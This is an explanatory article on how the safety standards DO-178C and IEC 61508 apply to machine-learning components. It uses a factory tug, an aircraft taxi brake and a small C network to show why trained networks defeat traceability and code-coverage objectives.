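# DO-178C, IEC 61508 and the assurance of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

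## What does it mean to assure a safety-critical system, and what changes when part of it is learned?

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, medical devices and the shutdown systems of chemical plants, and most of these systems now depend on software. Two standards guide much of how engineers build such software and justify relying on it. DO-178C (2011) covers software on board aircraft, and IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in industry. Both were written for systems that people design by hand. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples, which causes most of the difficulty in assuring it.

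Avionics software developers follow DO-178C to get aviation authorities' approval. The evidence they must supply depends on the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that reflects how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) treats it as the classic case of a standard that works in both the US and Europe.

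Makers of machinery and process plant use IEC 61508 for control and protection systems that guard against dangers such as fires, explosions and moving parts (examples from the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety). Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits its permitted probability of failure.

A driverless tug that tows carts through a factory might have a forward-facing camera and a computer that processes each image and applies the brake if the image contains an obstacle. The tug would come under IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. A similar camera and brake on a taxiing aircraft would come under DO-178C. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a trade-press article, reports on an aircraft that stopped for an unexpected object on the taxiway with no pilot input.

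A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as the tug rolling towards a person with nobody aboard to stop it. A safety function is what the system must do to keep the hazard from causing an injury, which here means stopping the tug before it reaches an obstacle. Everything from the lens to the brake pads helps carry out this function, and the image-processing software is only one part. Engineers analyse the hazards and write requirements based on that analysis. One requirement might be that the system shall command the brake within 200 milliseconds when an object at least 30 centimetres high is in the tug's path less than 8 metres ahead.

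In verification, engineers check that the product meets its requirements. In validation, they check that the requirements are the right ones. A team could place 30-centimetre boxes at many distances up to 8 metres, record a prompt brake command every time, and have good grounds to call the requirement verified. It would still be a bad requirement, because a person who has fallen and lies flat may be less than 30 centimetres high. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for comparing candidate models during development on data held back from training, which is a different activity.)

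Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product complies with the rules. For an aircraft, the designer must show that each system performs its intended function and that the design keeps the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. Assurance is the wider term. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines it as all the activities and artifacts that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". Even if the tug is safe, its makers have not assured it until they can show why it is safe.

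The justification for a conventional system depends heavily on its specification. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe defines correctness using ψ, the conditions that hold before the software runs, and φ, the conditions the requirements demand afterwards. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true. Suppose the tug carried a laser rangefinder instead of the camera. Then ψ could be "the measured distance is below 8 metres" and φ "the brake command is on", and a tester could work out the right answer for any reading without running the software. Goodloe calls a requirement this precise an actionable specification. It defines wrong behaviour as well as right behaviour, and a tester needs both.

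### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Suppose a solder joint in the camera cracks after years of vibration, so the image goes dark and the tug does not brake. IEC 61508 classes this as a random hardware failure, meaning one that occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. Ladkin (2018) warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what statisticians mean by the word, in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list post that reproduces the standard's definitions.

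Nobody can predict when a particular joint will crack, but the failure rate across many parts is predictable. If a camera fails twice per million hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 cameras that each run 5,000 hours a year will produce about ten failures a year. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* says the rate is constant only during a component's useful life, after the early burn-in period and before parts begin to wear out.

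Now suppose that the hardware is sound, but the tug does not brake for pallets in black plastic film because its developers trained it on images that included no such pallet. This is a systematic failure. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, describes a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or similar factors can remove the cause. The notes that Ladkin reproduces fit this case well. Repair without modification will usually not help, and the tug will still hit the pallet if a technician replaces the camera. Simulating the cause brings the failure back, so replaying the same image will produce the same miss. The listed causes include human error in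 the safety requirements and in software design.

IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic one, so the errors of a trained network are systematic failures, even though people often describe them with percentages. According to the standard's notes, engineers can quantify the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. However, the word "deterministic" in the definition of systematic failure covers only the link from cause to failure. The tug still encounters black pallets by chance and with some frequency, and statistical arguments about software start from the frequency of such encounters.

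### Training, weights and inference

A neural network is a large formula. Its basic unit, the node, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The numbers w are the network's weights, and b is another adjustable constant that engineers often count as a weight. Nodes form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Goodloe mentions networks that are "opaque" because they have thousands of nodes in more than a hundred layers.

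A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. In supervised learning, the method that aviation regulators have given the most attention, people first collect and label examples. For the tug, these might be 100,000 factory images, each labelled "obstacle" or "clear". As EASA describes in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the algorithm then runs the examples through the model, a cost function measures the difference between the outputs and the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more accurate. Training repeats these steps many times. Inference means running the trained network on an image to get an output. It is arithmetic with fixed weights and involves no learning.

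On the tug, ordinary code shrinks each camera image to the size the network accepts. The network computes a score between 0 and 1, and other ordinary code commands the brake if the score is 0.5 or higher. The trained model and the data processing around it form an ML component. EASA calls much the same thing an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded collection of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a trained model.

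All of this assumes that the weights do not change after training. The FAA calls such a model "learned AI", and it is often informally called frozen. The tug's manufacturer may use images collected in service to train a better version, but that version needs its own assurance before anyone installs it. What the FAA calls "learning AI" keeps adjusting itself in operation, so the network steering the tug may differ from the one engineers examined. They cannot qualify every version. The assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. A frozen network like the tug's is easier to assure, though still hard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's initial approvals will concentrate on static models.

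### Four properties that go by the name of determinism

Engineers use "deterministic" for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. This makes a common objection to neural networks in safety systems, that they are not deterministic, ambiguous. The FAA's roadmap describes frozen models as "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and, five pages later, calls for testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI". Both descriptions can be right if they refer to different properties.

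A deterministic program always generates the same output from a specific input, according to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, which notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may qualify. Ordinary testing depends on this property. *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, says many developers assume that testers can control the inputs, that the same inputs lead to a single outcome, and that tests are therefore repeatable. If an engineer feeds a stored image to the tug's network twice, the two scores should be identical to the last bit. Frozen weights do not guarantee this, because the order in which a processor adds numbers can vary and change the rounding, but engineers can achieve it if they control the hardware and software tightly enough.

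**The output arrives within a bounded time.** In real-time engineering, this is often all that "determinism" means. NI, a maker of test and control equipment, defines it in its documentation as how consistently a system executes tasks within a time constraint. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines it, following an earlier avionics standard, as a predictable outcome, in a specific period of time, with repeatability. Programs running at once on a multi-core processor compete for memory and internal connections, so a program can take much longer than it would alone. At 3 metres per second, the tug covers 60 centimetres in the 200 milliseconds that its requirement allows, and 3 metres if the answer takes a second.

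Speed alone does not solve this. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, a 2020 paper on timing predictability, points out that rarely run branches can hide delays from testing, and that software implementations of neural networks can be very difficult to time. One remedy it discusses is to run the network on a processor that lets engineers derive the execution time of each path through the code. A firm upper limit on execution time is still a realistic goal for the tug's network, because an ordinary image network performs the same number of multiplications whether the picture shows an empty aisle or a crowd.

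**People can predict the behaviour on new inputs.** Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007), in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, drew the distinction that matters here, between "ideal" and "functional" determinism. A system is ideally deterministic if exactly repeated inputs give exactly repeated outputs. It is functionally deterministic if inputs that an observer cannot tell apart also give repeatable outputs. (The labels are no safe guide. arc42, a reference site for software architects, uses "functional determinism" for what Neidhoefer and colleagues call ideal.)

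One example is a drone that turns right if the relative heading to an obstacle is zero degrees or more, and left otherwise. If it meets one obstacle at +0.01° and another at −0.01°, an observer who can judge angles to within one degree sees it make opposite manoeuvres in what looks like the same situation. In four simulated runs of a popular collision-avoidance method, with five vehicles and only slight noise in the starting positions, the vehicles ended up on drastically different paths. A second guidance method kept to the same pattern even with significant noise, so this kind of predictability is at least partly a design choice for a conventional controller.

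The tug has the drone's problem in a worse form. Two successive frames of the same pallet look identical to a person, but sensor noise makes many of the pixel values slightly different. The network may give 0.51 for one frame and 0.49 for the other, and the brake command comes on and goes off again. Replay either frame and the result will be bit-for-bit the same, which is little comfort, because in service the camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same frame twice. Goodloe gives a formal condition that would exclude such flips. If N(x) is the network's label for image x, the network is locally robust at a particular image x₀ when

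for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

or in words, when no change smaller than δ alters the label. But the condition only covers the neighbourhood of an image that somebody already has. It gives no help with the first black pallet.

How predictable a trained model is depends on what one wants to predict. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the outputs of trained models are "neither random nor unpredictable", since they follow the statistics of the training data and similar inputs get consistent responses. Goodloe is less optimistic, because nothing defines precisely how the system responds to inputs it has not met before, so at best one can make a statistical argument. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since an engineer may have good reason to think that a network labels 99 in 100 ordinary factory images correctly and still have no idea what it will do with the next odd one.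 EASA describes the main challenge in similar terms, as gaining confidence that trained models will perform adequately on unseen operational data and stay robust in all foreseeable conditions.

**The behaviour follows from written requirements.** The drone that turns left or right at zero degrees meets this condition. A reviewer can explain both manoeuvres, however baffling they look from outside, by pointing to the requirement and then to the line of code. The reviewer can't do this with a trained network. According to the FAA's roadmap, a designer in traditional engineering derives each lower-level requirement from a higher one and can justify the step. Training breaks those links. The weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements, and nobody can trace thousands of them back to a requirement about obstacles 30 centimetres high.

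Often there is no written requirement to trace to, so better record-keeping would not restore traceability. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, given only gigabytes of bird pictures, and "obstacle" is no easier to define in pixels. Where engineers can state the right answer independently, as they can with a rangefinder or in some collision-avoidance systems, he thinks established methods can carry over to a learned component. Perception is the hard case, and it is also where engineers most want to use machine learning, because no conventional method works as well.

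The tug's makers can therefore freeze the weights, software and processor, and get bit-for-bit repeatable outputs within a firm deadline. They will still have no chain of requirements behind the weights and no assurance about how the network will handle the next unfamiliar image. This raises three questions. Why does DO-178C, which depends on that chain, fit a trained network so badly? How far can an IEC 61508-style budget for failure probability make up for what is missing? And what does bitwise reproducibility add to a safety argument, given that a wrong answer can be as repeatable as a right one?

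## How does DO-178C build confidence in software?

Engineers who follow DO-178C gain confidence in software mainly from how they specify, write and check it, and hardly at all from counting its failures. RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, publishes the standard, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update of DO-178B (1992) rather than a rewrite, so accounts of the older edition are still a good guide to its structure. Manufacturers may propose another method. Those that choose DO-178C should satisfy every objective for their software's level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

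An automatic taxi brake on an airliner is an example of a function that DO-178C fits well, because no part of it is trained. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the software commands the brakes if the object is too close.

### From a hazard to a level

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the brake function failed. It could fail to brake for an object, or it could brake when nobody wants it to. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function, as is the case here. The pilots can still press the pedals if the automatic brake stays off during taxiing, but the aircraft may leave the runway at high speed if the brake comes on at full force during the take-off run.

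Engineers call each such outcome a failure condition and classify it by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives five classes and, for all but the mildest, a limit on the average probability per flight hour. The class also determines the design assurance level. The table includes Rushby's (2017) count of the DO-178C objectives at each level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, at most about | Level | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
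|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Rushby reconstructs the rough budget behind the figure of 10⁻⁹. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. For engineers to expect none of them during the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about 1/(10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

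Modern fleets fly many more hours than that. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* puts the Airbus A320 family's operating experience at 10⁸ hours. If 100 failure conditions each occurred at exactly the limit, they would cause about ten catastrophes in that time. The FAA treats the numerical limits as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment.

It also forbids any single failure from leading to a catastrophic condition, regardless of any calculated probability. Multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A second computer running the same brake program would therefore not be enough, because one fault in the program could make both fail. The designers would also need a different safeguard, such as a separate circuit that blocks automatic braking at high speed.

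If engineers class unwanted braking during take-off as catastrophic, they assign the brake software to Level A. The level depends on what the aircraft does with the software's output. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical system that reads runway signs through a camera. It could be Level D if it only reads the signs aloud to the pilot. It could be Level C if it can also brake the aircraft, provided it works only during taxiing and the pilot can override it. If an aircraft with no pilot steers by the signs, the same function needs Level B or A.

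### From requirements to object code

Engineers can find design errors in simple systems by testing everything, but the FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex ones. Even the taxi brake has too many possible inputs to test. If the distance and the speed are both 32-bit numbers, they have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take some 585,000 years. Manufacturers may therefore use development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this effort must be.

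DO-178C expresses that rigour as objectives, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements", and largely leaves the choice of method to the developer. In the older DO-178B, 40 of the 66 Level A objectives concern verification (Brosgol and Comar, 2010, *DO-178C*). The rest cover planning, development, version and change control, quality assurance, and communication with the certification authority.

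The brake function passes through five forms on its way to the aircraft:

- **System requirement.** The aircraft shall brake automatically for obstacles while taxiing, and whenever the pilot presses the stop button.
- **High-level software requirement.** The software shall command the brakes within 200 milliseconds if an object is less than 50 metres ahead and the ground speed is below 15 metres per second, or if the stop button is pressed.
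- **Low-level requirement.** Every 50 milliseconds, a named routine shall read three named variables, compare them with the limits and set the brake command. This is enough detail for a programmer to write the code without asking anything further.
- **Source code.** The programmer writes the routine in a language such as Ada or C.
- **Object code.** A compiler translates the routine into instructions for the processor.

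The speed limit in the high-level requirement comes from the hazard analysis. It prevents the brake from reacting to an object during take-off.

Traceability links these forms in both directions, so anyone can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

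Some requirements arise only during design. The brake's designers might decide to discard any distance reading that differs from the previous one by more than 10 metres, because dust causes false readings. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the designers must send it to the safety engineers, who might object that a truck pulling out in front of the aircraft would also cause a jump that large.

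People review the result of each step, comparing the high-level requirements with the system requirements, the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the low-level requirements. Code reviewers also look for problems that no requirement mentions, such as arithmetic overflow, uninitialized variables, and routines that could take too long. DO-178B has no objectives for verifying source code at Level D, which partly explains why Level D has far fewer objectives than Level C.

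Ansys, an engineering software company, explains that objectives "with independence" need verification by someone who did not produce the item. If a programmer misreads a speed limit of 15 metres per second as 15 knots, about half that speed, and also writes the tests, the tests will probably contain the same mistake and the code will pass. A second person has a fair chance of reading the requirement correctly. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more.

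### Requirements-based tests and structural coverage

Testers derive test cases from the requirements. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists two kinds, normal-range cases and robustness cases. A normal-range case for the brake might have an object 45 metres ahead and a ground speed of 10 metres per second. In a robustness case, the rangefinder might return a negative distance or nothing.

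The team then measures how much of the code these tests exercised. Brosgol and Comar give four explanations for code that no test reached. If a test is missing, the team adds it, and if a requirement is missing, the team writes one. The team must remove dead code, which serves no purpose. It may keep deactivated code, which developers include deliberately but do not use in this configuration, if it can show that the code will not run.

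How thorough the measurement must be depends on the level. The brake routine might read:

```
brake := off;
if (distance < 50.0 and speed < 15.0) or stop_button then
   brake := on;
end if;
```

The three conditions are A (object near), B (speed below the limit) and C (button pressed). The whole expression, (A and B) or C, is a decision.

Statement coverage, which applies at Levels A to C, means that the tests have run every statement at least once. One test with the button pressed achieves this for the routine. Decision coverage, which applies at Levels A and B, means that every decision has come out both true and false and that every entry and exit point of the program has been used. Adding a second test, with all three conditions false, achieves this for the routine. Neither test involves a nearby object, so they would not detect a wrong distance in the code.

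Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for Level A only, closes this gap. Besides decision coverage, every condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: object near | B: speed below limit | C: button pressed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | On |
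| 2 | False | True | False | Off |
| 3 | True | False | False | Off |
| 4 | True | False | True | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the brake's state changes. Test 3 also directly checks the dangerous case, in which an object is ahead of an aircraft at take-off speed and the brake should stay off.

This decision needs at least four tests. A affects the outcome only when B is true and C is false, so showing its effect requires tests 1 and 2. B affects the outcome only when A is true and C is false, so showing its effect also requires test 3. The button is unpressed (C is false) in all three, so showing C's effect requires a fourth test. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024.

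MC/DC still misses some errors. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote A and (B or C), the four tests would all pass and again achieve full MC/DC, but the stop button would do nothing unless there was an object within 50 metres. An ordinary test of the requirement, pressing the button with a clear path ahead, would expose the mistake. Coverage shows where a set of tests is incomplete, but the tests themselves have to come from a careful reading of the requirements.

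Rushby sees two purposes in MC/DC besides thorough testing. Tests based on the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the criterion forces developers to write detailed requirements. It also reveals code that seems unreachable but might run in unforeseen circumstances.

Three supplements adapt the objectives to particular techniques. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof, as long as the method cannot miss an error of the kind it is meant to find. The model-based supplement, DO-331, covers projects that express the requirements or the design as diagrams or executable models, often with a tool that generates code from them. The third, DO-332, is for object-oriented programming. A companion document, DO-330, covers how tools are qualified.

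### Why Level A has no failure rate

Software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition must meet the Level A objectives. The failure condition must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, but this figure is not a failure rate for the software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote DO-178C's statement that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Safety engineers therefore cannot use a software level in their calculations as they would the failure rate of a valve or a sensor. A table published by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, prints 10⁻⁹ beside Level A under the heading "Failure rate", which readers could mistake for a limit on how often the software fails.

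DO-178C also contains a short section on software reliability models, which predict failures from information such as a program's structure or the rate at which developers find defects. It offers no guidance on these models. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015) quotes the reason, which is that the methods available at the time did not give "results in which confidence can be placed".

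Daniels and Tudor think this caution is right. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood the opposing view that engineers can treat software failures as a random process, because the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance, as black pallets do for the factory tug. The leap-year example does not refute this view, but it shows that a failure-free record is poor evidence when the conditions that cause failure did not arise during it.

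This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The safety targets are probabilities, while the objectives concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Rushby's answer, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. For a system that acts on demand, the simplified form is:

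P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, given that it is imperfect)

Reviews, traceability and coverage provide evidence about P(imperfect), while operational testing provides evidence about the probability that imperfect software will fail. Nuclear regulators typically assume that protection software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so their case for safety depends entirely on P(imperfect) being low. The extra objectives at Level A can therefore be worth having even though nobody can quantify what each one contributes.

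### The safety record

Brosgol and Comar reported in 2010 that software certified to Level A had caused no deaths in commercial aviation. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard.

Such claims depend on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The code did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous, so a count of failures that includes only departures from requirements can leave these crashes out.

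Less serious events have also occurred. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* reports that in 2005 a software error on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let a flight-data unit accept readings from a failed accelerometer, and the aircraft made uncommanded manoeuvres. Rushby lists several other incidents and one accident with serious injuries, an Airbus A330 upset off Western Australia in 2008.

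Even a record with no incidents would not establish a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. From the A320 family's 10⁸ hours, Rushby concludes only that its rate is probably no worse than 10⁻⁸. For aircraft software in general, Rushby suggests that the rate may be 10⁻⁷ or worse, because the programs involved in the incidents had run for far less than 10⁹ hours. If extensive testing of whole aircraft already keeps imperfect software's chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, then the chance that software developed to DO-178B Level A is imperfect may be about 1 in 10,000 or higher. On these rough guesses, the standard by itself provides much less assurance than a rate of 10⁻⁹ would require.

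It is also hard to separate the standard's effect from other influences on safety. Investigators study every accident, and the lessons go into later designs. Aircraft change slowly, and the companies that build their systems have long experience. FAA-approved engineers inside those companies follow the projects. No comparable fleet was built under these conditions without DO-178, so nobody can measure the difference the standard makes. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives.

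The incidents offer some evidence about which parts of the process work. According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures have come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. That is a good reason to credit DO-178C's chain from software requirements to code, which a trained network lacks. It is also a reason to worry more about the step before it, where engineers turn the aircraft's needs into software requirements.

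## Which DO-178C objectives can a trained network not meet?

A team building a trained network can meet many of DO-178C's objectives in the usual way. It can plan the project, control versions, write correct code for the network's arithmetic and test the finished software against written requirements. The difficulty arises between those requirements and the code, where DO-178C expects low-level requirements that people can read, trace and test.

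According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, two early aviation industry reports found that traditional methods alone do not give enough confidence in machine-learning systems. The first, *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), covered a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The second, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988/ER-022), is a joint "statement of concerns" that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published in April 2021. It compares the existing software, hardware and system standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems, and outlines what a new standard would need.

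In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the objectives one by one. In their scheme, engineers train the network before software development begins, then give the programmers a complete list of its operations and weights, which serves as the low-level requirements. The table summarises the main results.

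| Objective | Levels | With a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, version control, quality assurance | A–D | Met |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | A–D | Met for the written part |
| Low-level requirements are accurate and trace to high-level ones | A–C | Not met |
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | A–C | Met |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A–D | Met |
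| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A–C | Not met |
| Tests exercise the structure of the code | A–C | Met, but with little value |
| Parameter data are correct and complete | A–D | Not met, if the weights count as parameter data |

### A dataset in place of a specification

Engineers can write some requirements for a network. For the runway-sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues required the network to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, process an image within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95% of the signs in a dataset. A tester can check all three. The detection requirement differs from every requirement for the taxi brake because a network can miss one sign in 25 and still comply.

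None of these requirements describes what a sign looks like. The FAA has a design standard for airport signs, so engineers could at least write down the colours and lettering. They would have no such standard to draw on if a camera replaced the rangefinder on the taxi brake and a network had to recognise any "obstacle", which could be a suitcase, a deer or a towbar lying on the ground.

The training images have to supply the rest of the specification. In the runway-sign study, the team treated the training set as part of the requirements, and reviewers checked it for accuracy and consistency. This was practical because the set held only about 275 synthetic images. Reviewers can find wrong labels this way, but missing images are harder to notice. When early versions of the network did worse than expected on the test images, the team traced most of the failures to a shortage of training images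 for some conditions and to slightly misplaced boxes around some of the signs. These problems correspond to missing and incorrect requirements in a conventional project.

A labelled image also specifies much less than a written requirement, because the label "obstacle" gives an answer for that image only, whereas "less than 50 metres" gives an answer for every distance. Training extends the answer to other images in a way that nobody has written down or approved. In a conventional project, developers would send choices like these to the safety engineers as derived requirements. A trained network may contain thousands of such choices, but the developers have no list of them to send.

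### Weights without reasons

Developers can print out every weight and connection in a network, but Redman and colleagues point out that this information does not describe the intended behaviour. One difficulty is the number of parameters. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, estimates that a detector for high-resolution camera images can have around 100 million. A reviewer reading one per second without a break would need more than three years to read them all.

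However much effort a team spends, it cannot trace each weight in a trained network to a requirement. A programmer who writes "50.0" in a brake routine can point to the requirement that contains the number. A weight has its value only because that value, together with all the others, reduced the error on the training set. If the team trains the network again from a different random starting point, it will probably get different weights that perform about as well, so it cannot use the requirement to justify why a particular weight is 0.31 and not 0.12. EASA's proposed "learning assurance" includes records that link each model to its data and training run. These records document how the weights were produced but do not justify their individual values.

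One reply is to treat the weights as parameter data rather than as part of the design. DO-178C allows for parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables, that change what software does without changing its executable code. An airline might load a different table of stopping distances for each type of aircraft. Weights look similar because they are also numbers that general-purpose code reads from a file. A developer could try to verify the code once and then treat each new network as new data.

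Dmitriev and colleagues reject this route because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. That is feasible for a table of stopping distances, but they consider it impossible for a large network, in which the data determine almost everything the software does. Their objection is weaker for a small network with a few numerical inputs, because dense testing or mathematical proof might cover the whole range of inputs.

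### Full coverage from two tests

Suppose that engineers replace the handwritten distance-and-speed rule in the taxi brake with a tiny network, leaving the stop button aside. In C, the code could be:

```c
static const float W1[2][2] = {{1, 0}, {0, 1}};
static const float B1[2] = {-49, -14};
static const float W2[2] = {-1, -1};
static const float B2 = 1;

int brake(const float x[2])   /* x[0]: distance, x[1]: speed */
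{
    float score = B2;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float sum = B1[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
            sum += W1[i][j] * x[j];
        if (sum > 0)
            score += W2[i] * sum;
    }
    return score > 0;
}
```

Each pass through the outer loop computes one node. The first node becomes positive when the object is more than 49 metres away, and the second when the speed is above 14 metres per second. A positive node lowers the score, and the brake comes on if the final score is above zero. (These weights are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to check. Training would produce untidier ones.)

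The network behaves almost like the original rule, which turns the brake on when an object is nearer than 50 metres and the speed is below 15 metres per second. But at 49.8 metres and 14.8 metres per second, the rule turns the brake on, while the network's score is −0.6 and the brake stays off.

A single test, with an object at 80 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, runs every statement and makes every decision except the final comparison come out both true and false. A second test, at 45 metres and the same speed, gives the final comparison its other outcome. Each decision contains only one condition, so these two tests achieve full MC/DC, the strictest coverage that DO-178C requires.

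Suppose the second number in W2 is 0 instead of −1, so that the network ignores speed. Both tests still pass and coverage remains complete, but the brake comes on at take-off speed for an object 45 metres ahead. MC/DC required the team to test a nearby object at high speed in the handwritten version, because the speed limit was a condition in the code. The network stores that limit as a number in a table, and code coverage does not depend on what the tables contain.

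A network with 100 million weights can run on loops similar to those of a smaller network, with larger bounds. Dmitriev and colleagues cite DeepXplore, an earlier experiment on network testing, in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage".

Researchers have responded with measures that count nodes instead of lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) surveys them. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of nodes that at least one test activates. For the two brake tests it is 50%, because neither test activates the speed node. The measure can be useful, since a tester who noticed this might add a test at a higher speed and find the fault. However, a single test at 80 metres and 20 metres per second activates both nodes, which gives 100% coverage, and the faulty network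 passes that test too.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed four stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC. One requires a pair of inputs between which exactly one node in a layer changes sign and a node in the next layer also changes sign. In the correct brake network, a distance of 45 metres at speeds of 10 and 20 metres per second gives such a pair for the speed node. The faulty network has no such pair, which should alert the tester.

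The brake network is also unusually easy to interpret, because one node stands for distance and the other for speed. In an image network, an uncovered node does not usually point to an untested requirement, and someone still has to decide the right answer for any input that activates it. In *Utility of Neural Network Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) concluded that the existing measures could not give as much confidence as requirements-based coverage gives for traditional software. Ashmore was also a co-author of the criteria modelled on MC/DC. Ashmore and Banks did see other uses for the measures, such as choosing between two networks that perform about equally well or watching for unusual activity in service.

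### Behaviour that nobody asked for

DO-178C relies on traceability and coverage to expose code that does something no requirement calls for. Neither works for a network's weights, so developers need some other evidence that the network has no harmful extra behaviour. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) call this property "innocuity", a term from a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. A system has it if the parts not needed for the intended behaviour cannot have an unacceptable impact.

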